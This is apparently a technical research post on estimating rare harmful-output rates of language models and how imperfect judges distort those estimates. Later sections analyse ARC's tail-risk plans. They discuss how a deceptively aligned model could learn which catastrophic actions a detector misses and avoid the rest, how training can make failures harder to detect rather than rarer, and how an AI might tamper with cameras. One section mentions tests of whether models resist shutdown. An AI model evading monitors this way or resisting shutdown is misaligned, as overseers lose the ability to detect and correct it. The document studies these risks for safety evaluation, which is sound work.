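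The brute-force estimates are imprecise at low rates. Ten flags in 10,000 samples give an estimate of $10^{-3}$, with a 95% interval from about $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$. Angell and colleagues also excluded every request for which brute force produced no flags, which removed 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B and left about 56. The comparison therefore supports the method down to roughly $10^{-4}$, the rate at which 10,000 samples yield a single flag.

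Some published estimates are far lower. For one StrongREJECT request about belittling a person because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$. If that is the true flagged rate, the judge must wrongly flag fewer than five in a trillion of Phi-4's ordinary refusals. Confirming this by the $3/n$ rule would take about 600 billion refusals.

A small importance sampling run would almost never include such a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flagged one ordinary refusal in a million, the flagged rate would be at least about $10^{-6}$, but a run of 1,000 proposal samples would very probably contain none of those refusals and would return something like $10^{-12}$. The estimator is unbiased only on average over many runs. Most runs would miss the false alarm, and the rare run that included it would give an estimate that is far too high. The estimate can also miss real failures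 of a kind that the proposal model seldom writes, for the same reason.

### Agreement with brute force

The brute-force and weighted estimates use the same judge, so both converge on the same flagged rate however accurate the judge is. If the judge misses half of all failures, both estimates are half the true rate and still agree. Their agreement is evidence that the weights are right and that the proposal model covers the flagged answers, but it is not evidence about $s$ or $f$.

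Suppose a request has a true failure probability of $10^{-3}$, and the judge misses half of the failures and raises no false alarms. The flagged rate is then $5 \times 10^{-4}$. Ten thousand ordinary samples yield about five flags, and the 95% interval, from about $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$, includes the true value. If 10,000 proposal samples are as informative as 200,000 ordinary ones, in line with the upper end of the reported saving, the interval shrinks to between about $4.1 \times 10^{-4}$ and $6.1 \times 10^{-4}$, well below the true value.

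So missed failures can outweigh sampling error for a tester who uses importance sampling but not for one who samples directly, even with the same request and the same judge. This happens when importance sampling makes the sampling error small enough for the judge's misses to matter.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges are fallible and could introduce error into the estimates, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection. They also point out that better judges cost more to run, which makes an efficient sampler more valuable. This seems right to me as far as cost goes. At 1,000 answers per request instead of 10,000, a full run on one model needs 313,000 judgments rather than 3.13 million, and a tester could spend the savings on a slower and more accurate judge.

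### Where the judge's cut-off sits

The StrongREJECT judge scores each response at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Angell and colleagues count a response as harmful only if it scores 0.75 or 1, so a response that scores 0.5 counts as harmless even though it gives some help. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B responded to a request about forged identity documents by warning that they are illegal and then offering general steps. The judge scored this response at 0.75, so it counted as harmful.

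*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices matter by applying different detectors to the same outputs. An automated attack on two Llama models produced 1,040 responses, of which the first author labelled 48 (4.6%) as harmful. The table gives results for four ready-made detectors and for a GPT-4o judge that scored responses from 1 to 5. The four detectors' flagged rates are calculated from their error counts, and the judge's approximate error counts are calculated from its flagged rates and its reported agreement with the annotator.

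| Detector | Failures missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge, score of 3 or more | about 16 | about 16 | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o judge, score of 5 only | about 38 | about 4 | 1.3% |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

With the cut-off at 3, the GPT-4o judge reproduced the annotator's rate of 4.6% even though it missed about a third of the failures, because it raised about as many false alarms as it missed failures. Counting only the top score removed most of the false alarms but also missed about 22 more real failures. OpenAI Moderation missed nearly three quarters of the failures, but its flagged rate still looks reasonable. At a true rate of $10^{-4}$, these errors would no longer cancel, because false alarms would far outnumber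 the real failures.

The cut-off matters less for some judges. Another judge in the comparison scored responses from 0 to 10, and its flagged rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off tried, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10. The labels come from a single annotator, so Wan and colleagues treat them as one explicit reference rather than as ground truth. A different annotator would change the error counts somewhat, but the labels do not affect how the flagged rate changes with the cut-off.

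In importance sampling, the number of answers scoring near the cut-off is a poor guide to how much moving it would change the estimate, because the answers have different weights. In the earlier example, 100 flagged answers with weights of 1/2,000 gave an estimate of $10^{-4}$. Suppose another 40 answers scored 0.5 and had weights of 1/200, meaning the original model was only 200 times less likely than the proposal model to write them. This might happen if partial help is closer to the original model's normal behaviour. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would add $40/200 = 0.2$ to the sum of the weights and raise the estimate to $5 \times 10^{-4}$. A tester who stores each answer's score and weight can recalculate the estimate at every cut-off without drawing new samples.

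### Measuring the judge on proposal samples

Proposal samples are an obvious place to check a judge, because they contain plenty of failures for people to read. But the proposal model may fail in different proportions from the original. The relevant sensitivity is the one for the original model's failures, and estimating it from proposal samples requires the same weights $w_i = P(y_i \mid x)/Q(y_i \mid x)$ as the rate itself. With $F_i = 1$ for a real failure and $C_i = 1$ for a flag,

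$$\hat s = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, F_i\, C_i}{\sum_i w_i\, F_i}$$

Return to the model whose failures are 30% blunt and 70% subtle, with a judge that catches 95% of the blunt ones and 5% of the subtle ones, for a sensitivity of 0.32. Suppose the proposal model's failures are 90% blunt. Among 200 of them, the judge would catch 171 of 180 blunt failures and one of 20 subtle ones. The raw sensitivity is 172 out of 200, or 86%. Each blunt failure should have a relative weight of $0.3/0.9 = 1/3$ and each subtle one a weight of $0.7/0.1 = 7$, which gives

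$$\hat s = \frac{171 \times \tfrac13 + 1 \times 7}{180 \times \tfrac13 + 20 \times 7} = \frac{64}{200} = 0.32$$

Correcting the flagged rate with the raw 86% would leave the estimate at little more than a third of the true rate.

The reweighted figure is less precise than you would expect from 200 labels. If the judge had caught two of the 20 subtle failures instead of one, the result would have been 0.355. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives about 40, so these 200 failures provide about as much precision as 40 drawn directly from the original model.

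### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues start from elicitation probabilities. Write $\pi$ for the elicitation probability of one query. They convert it into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log \pi)$, which rises with $\pi$ and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. For the pattern called the Gumbel distribution, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above $\psi$ satisfies, far enough into the tail,

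$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and undoing the transformation gives its elicitation probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a} \qquad\qquad \pi_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

They use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, which they forecast as $\pi_n$. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, and they estimate it from the $n$ at which $\pi_n$ reaches that threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once when each of $n$ queries gets one answer, $1 - \prod_i (1-\pi_i)$. They simulate it by drawing elicitation probabilities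 from the observed values and, for the extreme tail, from the line.

### Three stand-ins for a harmful answer

The misuse experiments cover ten chemical and nine biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. Judging sampled answers to that many queries would have been very expensive, so Jones and colleagues mostly used events whose probability they could read directly from the model.

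In most of the experiments, the event is one exact sentence that contains a harmful fact. One pass through the model gives the sentence's probability, with no sampling noise and almost no false alarms. But this measure misses every other way of conveying the fact, including the same sentence with two ingredients in the opposite order. The share it misses varies between queries. A query that asks for a story or a numbered list might often produce a harmful answer but almost never the exact sentence, so the ten highest-ranked queries may not be the ten most dangerous.

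A second measure is the probability of one keyword from that sentence, given the query and all the words before it. These probabilities are much higher, partly because the calculation assumes that the model has already begun the harmful sentence. As Jones and colleagues say, the measure corresponds to an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer. For other users, it leaves out whether the model would begin the harmful sentence at all, which is the point where most refusals happen.

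The most realistic measure is the share of sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere. It allows any phrasing, but it misses instructions that avoid the keyword and counts warnings that include it. Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained the keyword, so at least the model can't trigger a flag by repeating the question. They drew 100 answers per query, or 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced a hit.

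Sampling also adds noise. If 10,000 queries all had an elicitation probability of exactly 1%, about 34 of them would show five or more hits in 100 answers. Ranking the queries by observed hits would put those 34 at the top, and they would look like a dangerous tail even though every query had the same probability.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues report errors as the average distance between forecast and outcome in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is off by a factor of ten.

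| Event | Quantity forecast | Average error (powers of ten) | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | about 50 |
| Exact sentence | Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | about 20 |
| Keyword probability | Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 6 to 7 |
| Keyword in sampled answers | Worst-query risk | 0.17 | about 1.5 |
| Keyword in sampled answers | Behaviour frequency | 0.76 | about 6 |

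A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an error of 2.4 for the worst-query risk of the exact sentence. The error of 0.17 is small partly because the task was easier, with at most 10,000 queries to forecast and probabilities that were already fairly high. Using the highest value in the test set as the forecast would have given an error of 0.47.

Each error compares a forecast with an outcome measured by the same stand-in, keyword counts. The 0.17 error therefore shows that keyword counts in small samples predict those in larger samples, but it doesn't measure how often the keyword accompanies usable instructions.

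Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned actions with multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown. The event was that the model chose a particular option, so they could read its probability from the model without a judge. The worst-query error was only 0.06. They caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour on open-ended ones.

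The extrapolation can also fail when the event is unambiguous. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their event was a response that begins with an offensive word, so again no judge was needed. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

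Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to the assumptions that the tail stays close to a straight line well beyond the test data and that the test set includes the kinds of query that turn out to be riskiest. They also show that the usual way of plotting the top scores makes the fitted line too steep on average, which raises the forecasts. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst-query risk in only 34% of their misuse forecasts.

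### How misses pass through the fit

Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.01 and the top 1-in-1,000 query has 0.05. Their scores are $-1.527$ and $-1.097$, so the score rises by 0.430 for each factor of ten in the number of queries. Two more factors of ten bring it to $-0.237$, and the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 query is

$$\pi = e^{-e^{0.237}} \approx 0.28$$

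A judge that misses half of the failures for every query would measure 0.005 and 0.025. The scores become $-1.667$ and $-1.305$, the rise per factor of ten shrinks to 0.362, and the forecast is about 0.17.

If the true tail follows the line exactly, the judge would flag the 1-in-100,000 query 14% of the time, half the true rate of 28%. A developer who used the same judge to check the 17% forecast against a larger set of queries would find 14% and conclude that the method had slightly overstated the risk, when it had actually understated it by 40%.

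The same judge has a much larger effect on the behaviour frequency. An elicitation probability of 0.5 corresponds to one query in about 2.5 million on the original line, but one in about 41 million on the line fitted to the judge's flags.

| Quantity | Every failure flagged | Half of failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the top 1-in-100,000 query | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Share of queries above 0.5 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 41 million |
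| Aggregate risk when three failures are expected | 95% | 78% |

A twofold error in the judge becomes a sixteenfold error in the behaviour frequency because the line is shallow near the threshold, so lowering it slightly moves the crossing point a long way. Jones and colleagues saw the same effect with the bell-curve method, where moderate underestimates of the top probabilities produced frequency errors of 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude. Multiplying a forecast frequency by $1/s$, which works for a simple flagged rate with no false alarms, would correct only a small part of the error.

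The forecast can be too low or too high if the judge misses a larger share of failures on some queries than on others. If it detects every failure on the 1-in-100 query but only half on the 1-in-1,000 query, the measured values are 0.01 and 0.025, the line is flatter, and the forecast for 1 in 100,000 drops from the correct 0.28 to 0.09. If it instead misses half the failures on the 1-in-100 query and none on the 1-in-1,000 query, the values are 0.005 and 0.05, the line is steeper, and the forecast rises to 0.38.

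False alarms can be just as misleading. A false-positive rate of 1% on every query would raise the two measured values to about 0.020 and 0.060. The smaller value rises by a larger proportion, so the line flattens and the forecast falls to 0.23. In a plain flagged rate, misses always lower the result and false alarms always raise it, but after extrapolation, a tester who knows only that the judge makes one kind of error cannot tell whether the forecast is too high or too low.

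Angell and colleagues suggest using their weighted estimates in place of the fixed sentences in this kind of forecast. They also made their own forecasts of the worst risk on unseen rewrites of the StrongREJECT requests. Replacing the fixed sentence with a judge would capture far more kinds of harmful answer, but it would also introduce false positives, which are rare when matching an exact sentence.

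### Penalising underestimates

Since a low estimate can give false reassurance, a tester might prefer a method that tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's score has a setting, $\alpha$, for this preference. At $\alpha = 1.5$, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate receive about the same penalty, and at $\alpha = 2$ the underestimate's penalty is nearly five times as large. They used the score to compare Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations with their own new method, which moves activations step by step towards the target token. With equal penalties, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, the recombination method scored better because it tends to overestimate.

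The event in these tests is still that the model's top choice is one exact token, so $s = 1$ and $f = 0$, and the penalty applies only to errors in estimating the flagged rate. With a judge that misses failures, there is no reason to expect an estimator's upward bias to match the correction needed for those misses. That correction is $1/s$, which depends on the judge, while the recombination method's bias comes from treating parts of the activations as independent when they are not, and it grows for the rarest tokens.

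## Failures that a detector cannot recognise

Dividing the flagged rate by the detector's sensitivity $s$ corrects for missed failures, at least in a simple count with no false alarms. This works only if $s is above zero and someone can measure it. Both conditions may fail when the model under test is more capable than the detector.

Suppose a model fails on one output in 1,000, all its failures are of one kind, and the detector raises no false alarms. The table compares three levels of sensitivity to that kind of failure.

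| Sensitivity | Flagged rate | Outputs per expected flag | Labelled failures per expected flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2,000 | 2 |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 1 billion | 1 million |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

If a detector's sensitivity $s$ is 0.5, a tester can measure it on a few hundred labelled failures and use it to correct the flagged rate. If $s$ is $10^{-6}$, the tester would need a billion outputs to expect one flag, and about a million labelled failures to see the detector catch one. If $s$ is zero, an estimate of zero is correct for the flagged rate, so a better estimation method can't help. Only another source of labels could reveal such failures, for example people reading outputs that the detector passed.

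A tester can't easily tell a sensitivity of $10^{-6}$ from zero. If the detector flags none of 1,000 labelled failures, the $3/n$ rule gives only an upper bound of 0.3% on $s$.

Most models fail in several ways, and a kind of failure that the detector never catches adds nothing to the flagged rate, however common it is.

### ARC's case for a weak detector

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that even a very low sensitivity would be enough for one purpose, which is to tell a deceptively aligned model from a benign one. Its example is an AI assistant that suggests actions for engineering projects and must never suggest one that causes large-scale harm. The developer can afford to run the detector during training but not on every suggestion afterwards. (Otherwise the developer could simply block whatever it flags.) The argument has five premises:

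1. A weaker AI system that the developer trusts can judge the stronger system's suggestions. It gets more time, can question the stronger system and run its own experiments, and may flag anything it doesn't understand.
2. A deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it has some probability of acting catastrophically on test inputs.
3. Catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident, so a benign model almost never produces one.
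4. The trusted system has at least a small chance of recognising a catastrophic action.
5. Somebody can estimate the resulting tiny probability without having to find an example.

If all five hold, the deceptive model has a higher flagged rate than the benign one, and the estimate only has to be accurate enough to show the difference. ARC accepts that the flagged rate may poorly approximate the true rate when the chance of detection is low.

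ARC also names two ways the detector could make the argument fail. The trusted system may have no chance of detecting some catastrophic actions, and the model may have learned this. Or the trusted system may mistake some harmless actions for catastrophic ones, much as image classifiers mislabel specially altered pictures, and some inputs may lead even benign models to produce those actions.

The fifth premise is also uncertain. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which the detector fires only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability $10^{-6}$. Multiplying these probabilities gives $10^{-18}$, and a tester could estimate all three from about three million samples. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. A deliberate decision by the model could cause all three to occur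 together.

ARC gives an example of this problem: a two-layer network for which assuming independence gives a probability of 50% when the right answer is 100%. It hopes to build estimators that detect such dependence. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, the team has since moved from language models to simpler networks with random weights. Estimating probabilities for a frontier model would be much harder.

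### How rare false alarms must be

Suppose a deceptive model acts catastrophically on $10^{-3}$ of test inputs and the detector catches one such act in a million. Real failures then contribute $10^{-9}$ to the flagged rate. Suppose also that the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in 100 million, whichever model wrote it:

$$r_{\text{benign}} = 10^{-8} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{deceptive}} = 10^{-9} + 10^{-8}(1 - 10^{-3}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-8}$$

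The two rates differ by only 10%. Even if the tester knew the false-positive rate exactly, plain sampling would need about 40 billion outputs to separate them by two standard errors. An estimator that can be off by a factor of ten would not separate them.

For the deceptive model's flagged rate to be at least ten times the benign model's, the false-positive rate has to satisfy, to a close approximation,

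$$f \le \frac{s\,p}{9}$$

With these numbers the limit is $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Confirming it by the $3/n$ rule would take about 27 billion harmless outputs with no flags.

Only the ratio of the sensitivity $s$ to the false-positive rate $f$ matters here, and with $p = 10^{-3}$ it has to be at least 9,000. A detector with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 10^{-4}$ would do as well as one with $s = 10^{-6}$ and $f = 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Letting the trusted system flag whatever it doesn't understand therefore helps only if it raises the sensitivity by a larger factor than it raises the false-positive rate.

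ARC describes the problem as false alarms being more common than a deceptive model's mistakes. That threshold is about right for a detector that catches most of the mistakes. In this example, false alarms are 100,000 times rarer than the mistakes but still hide them, because false alarms are ten times more common than the mistakes the detector catches.

The tester also has only one model to examine and doesn't know whether it is benign. To interpret a flagged rate of $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$, the tester would need to know the flagged rate for a benign model of similar ability on the same inputs. The detector's error rates on an older model may not apply, because the two models write different harmless outputs.

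ARC assumes that a developer can find a useful model that almost never triggers the detector. Training could produce such a model by teaching it to avoid harmless outputs that the detector wrongly flags, which would lower $f$ for that model. But the same training could lower $s$.

### When the model knows what the detector misses

A sensitivity of one in a million could mean that the detector has the same chance of catching each catastrophic action, perhaps because the judge's output is random. It could also mean that the detector always recognises one catastrophic action in a million and never recognises the rest. The flagged rate is $10^{-9}$ in both cases, provided the model's choice of action doesn't depend on the detector.

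If the model knows which actions the detector recognises and avoids them, the flagged rate stays at $10^{-9}$ in the first case and falls to zero in the second. ARC's argument therefore holds only if the detector has some minimum sensitivity to every catastrophic action the model might choose. A validation study can't guarantee that minimum because it measures average sensitivity over a sample of failures.

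If the detector has zero sensitivity and the same false-positive rate, the deceptive model's flagged rate is $9.99 \times 10^{-9}$, slightly below the benign model's $10^{-8}$, because the deceptive model writes slightly fewer harmless outputs for the detector to misjudge. Even a perfect estimate of the flagged rate would therefore make the deceptive model look very slightly safer.

For this to happen, undetectable actions have to exist and the model has to identify them without error. If the model misjudged the detector once in 10,000 attempts, and the detector caught the action each time, the sensitivity would be $10^{-4}$. ARC makes a similar point about an AI that guards a diamond and could tamper with the cameras watching the diamond. ARC suggests that even an AI skilled at tampering might get caught one time in a trillion.

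That would keep the sensitivity above zero, but the false-positive rate would have to be extremely low. With $s = 10^{-12}$ and $p = 10^{-3}$, the limit on $f$ is about $10^{-16}$. Confirming a rate that low by the $3/n$ rule would take about $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ harmless outputs, or roughly 30,000 years of ChatGPT's traffic at 2.5 billion messages a day. ARC's reply is right that a tiny chance of detection differs from none, but a tester who relies on sampling could not use the difference.

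### Matolcsi's doubts about assuming a detector

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote a series of posts on obstacles to its plans, and ARC recommends them to readers who want to understand the objections. He acknowledges that the assumption is attractive because, if the detector is a neural network and another network generates the inputs from random noise, "how often does this model cause a catastrophe?" becomes an exact mathematical question.

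Matolcsi doubts that this helps much. If the model searches the web or talks to people, its behaviour also depends on things outside the formal system. The network that generates the inputs has learned from real data, so explaining that network's behaviour means accounting for facts about the world, which could divert much of the effort from the model's capacity for harm. He also knows of no worked-out way to trace the detector's output back to the relevant parts of the model. This would be especially hard if the detector reasons at length while the model answers in one step.

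He thinks a slow, trustworthy detector is possible, but points out that this tacitly assumes a trusted system stays trustworthy when it runs for a very long time and many copies of it debate one another. He says ARC mostly meant the detector as an intermediate step and hoped to do without it later.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a member of ARC, offers a partial answer for real data. It proposes learning the input distribution from samples, because nothing has optimised the outside world to fool the developer, and using internals to analyse only the model. That might make the flagged rate easier to estimate, but the estimation problem would be just as well defined for a detector with zero sensitivity.

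### Training a model to lower the estimate

ARC wants to use these estimates for training as well as measurement. In the scheme it describes, one process searches for input distributions with a high flagged rate, while another trains the model to lower that rate. The flagged rate falls when failures become rarer, but also when they become harder to detect.

Suppose a model fails on $10^{-3}$ of inputs. Half of its failures are of a kind that the detector catches one time in 100, and half are of a kind that it never catches. With no false alarms, the flagged rate is $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and the average sensitivity is 0.005. The developer then trains the model until the flagged rate is $10^{-9}$, which could happen in several ways:

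| Effect of training | True rate afterwards | Sensitivity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds become 5,000 times rarer | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.005 |
| Only the detectable kind becomes rarer | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Undetectable failures replace detectable ones | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

A developer who measured the sensitivity before training would divide $10^{-9}$ by 0.005 and estimate the true rate as $2 \times 10^{-7}$. This estimate is correct in the first row but 2,500 times too low in the second and 5,000 times too low in the third. The flagged rate is $10^{-9}$ in every row, so the developer can't use it to tell which outcome occurred, and it doesn't steer training towards the first outcome rather than the others.

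Training directly on flagged outputs had a similar effect in the earlier example of blunt and subtle failures. A good estimator would let training act on failures too rare to appear in a sample, but it would not make the detector recognise new kinds of failure. Training can also favour models whose flagged rate the estimator understates, so both the estimator and the detector have to stay reliable under optimisation.

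Matolcsi suggests that the estimate could still be useful as a number to minimise, even if nobody treats it as a real probability. That seems reasonable for training, but once training has lowered the estimate, it is weak evidence of how often the model fails. Better evidence would have to come from a second detector that was not used in training, and that detector would help only if it recognised failures that the first one misses.

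### Why an output looked harmless

ARC hopes to deal with undetectable failures by determining whether an action looked harmless because it was harmless or because the model chose it to look that way. The idea goes back to ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, in which a system predicts what security cameras will show. The cameras may show a diamond because it is still in the vault or because somebody has tampered with the cameras. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether software could tell such cases apart with a reasonable amount of computation.

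ARC outlines the plan in a footnote. The developer first makes the detector $C$ robust enough that the model could fool it only by deliberately thinking about how to do so. Next comes a mechanistic explanation, based on the model's internals, of why $C$ normally raises no flag on the training distribution. An anomaly detector $A(x)$ then equals 1 when $C$ raises no flag for some unusual reason. Training lowers the probability that at least one of the two fires:

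$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\max\{C(M(x)),\, A(x)\}\right]$$

Write $a$ for the share of missed failures that the anomaly detector flags, and $b$ for the share of unflagged harmless outputs that it flags. When failures and false alarms are both rare, the combined flagged rate is close to

$$\left[s + (1-s)\,a\right]p + f + b$$

Even if $s$ is zero, failures now contribute $ap$, which is $10^{-5}$ when $a = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-3}$, far above the $10^{-9}$ in the earlier example. But $f + b$ has to be below about $10^{-6}$ for a tenfold separation from a benign model, so the anomaly detector could wrongly flag at most about one harmless output in a million.

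Matolcsi doubts that $b$ would be so low. Suppose a thief uses technology that never appeared in the training examples, and the AI guarding the diamond defeats it with equally new technology. The diamond is then safe for an unusual reason. Matolcsi expects new but harmless situations like this to cause false alarms constantly, while his colleagues at ARC expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. They had no working algorithm to settle the disagreement.

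He also gives a reason why $a$ might be close to zero. A deceptive model behaves well in training because that serves its long-term aims, and it later causes harm for the same reason, so an anomaly detector might find nothing unusual.

The plan has not advanced much since. In 2024 ARC said it had not prioritised better detectors because it thought the estimation methods were more likely to fail than the search for a definition of catastrophe worth estimating. The 2026 account by a member of ARC still includes training a model against the estimate, but it lists anomaly detection as optional and mostly set aside for now. According to the same account, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

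Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He writes in a footnote to *Returning to ARC* that mechanistic explanations should eventually let developers base training on the causes of a model's behaviour. He says ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main difficulty to be finding the explanations at all.

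## Correcting a measured rate with labelled examples

A developer with a calibration set, meaning outputs that already have trusted labels, can measure how often the detector errs and work backwards from the flagged rate to the true rate. Solving $r = sp + f(1-p)$ for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

The numerator removes the false alarms, and the denominator scales up the remainder to account for misses. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges.

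The denominator $s - f$ is Youden's $J$. It equals 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags failures and harmless outputs equally often, which leaves the formula undefined. The formula also assumes that the developer knows $s$ and $f$, and that both are the same on the calibration set as on the outputs being measured. The calibration set can be half failures even if the model almost never fails, but its mix of failure types must match that of the measured outputs unless the detector catches every type equally often. In the earlier example, the estimate was too low because the detector was validated only on blunt failures.

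### One false alarm in 10,000

Suppose a judge flags 200 of a million outputs, so $r = 2 \times 10^{-4}$. It has a sensitivity of 0.8, and it raised one false alarm on 10,000 harmless calibration outputs. The corrected rate is

$$p = \frac{2 \times 10^{-4} - 10^{-4}}{0.8 - 10^{-4}} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{-4}$$

One false alarm in 10,000 is weak evidence about $f$, however. The exact 95% interval runs from about $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$, and the corrected rate depends heavily on where in that interval $f$ lies:

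| False-positive rate $f$ | Corrected rate $p$ |
|---|---|
| $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0 |
| $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | $-4.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The last row is impossible because a probability can't be negative. If $s$ is at least as large as $f$, the flagged rate can't be lower than $f$, so a flagged rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ means $f$ is at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$, apart from sampling error. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applied this argument to Slovakia's mass testing programme. It treated every positive result as a possible false alarm and took its upper bound on $f$ from the county where that bound was lowest. Here the argument rules out the top of the interval for $f$, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about $2.5 \times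 10^{-4}$.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. With $n$ outputs to measure, $m_0$ harmless calibration outputs and $m_1$ calibration failures, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

The uncertainty about $s$ is weighted by $p^2$, which is tiny when failures are rare, while the uncertainty about $f$ has a weight of almost 1. If the developer measured $s$ on 100 failures, the three terms in the bracket are $2 \times 10^{-10}$, $10^{-8}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{-11}$. About 98% of the variance comes from $f$, and the standard error is as large as the estimate. The largest error in this example is therefore sampling error from the calibration set, not from the million outputs that the judge labelled.

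Narrowing the interval for $f$ takes many labels. To get the corrected rate to within 25% with 95% confidence, ignoring the other two terms, the developer would need about 600,000 harmless calibration outputs. If the true rate were $10^{-5}$ with the same $f$, the developer would need about 96 million.

Lee and colleagues calculate the interval using a standard small-sample adjustment, which adds one imaginary flagged output and one imaginary unflagged output to each group in the calibration set. This barely matters when $f$ is 0.3, but here it turns one false alarm in 10,000 into two in 10,002, which doubles $f$ and moves the centre of the interval almost to zero. The interval then runs from zero to about $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$.

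The same uncertainty affects a developer who only wants to show that a model is safe enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. It estimates the judge's error rates from a small labelled set and makes the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. A simple version would set the pass mark at the flagged rate expected when the failure rate equals the limit, minus 1.64 standard errors. With a limit of $10^{-5}$ and the judge above, that gives $1.08 \times 10^{-4} - 1.64 \times 10^{-4}$, which is negative, so no model could pass.

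### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Epidemiologists argued publicly about this problem in 2020. On 3 and 4 April, researchers tested about 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes Covid-19. They recruited residents through targeted advertisements, according to the published version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021). Fifty people tested positive, a raw rate of 1.5%. After adjusting for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, the researchers initially reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had antibodies. That implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the official count, and a fatality rate well below most other estimates.

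*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) reanalyses the data. The test had given 2 false positives on 401 known negatives and had caught 103 of 122 known positives. Gelman and Carpenter first treat the error rates as known, with $f = 0.5\%$ and $s = 0.8$. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives 1.3%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the rate looks clearly above zero.

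But two false positives in 401 are compatible with an $f$ from about 0.06% to 1.8%. The top of that range is above the raw rate of 1.5%, so all 50 positives could have been false. When Gelman and Carpenter let both error rates vary within what the validation data allow, they get a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the true rate.

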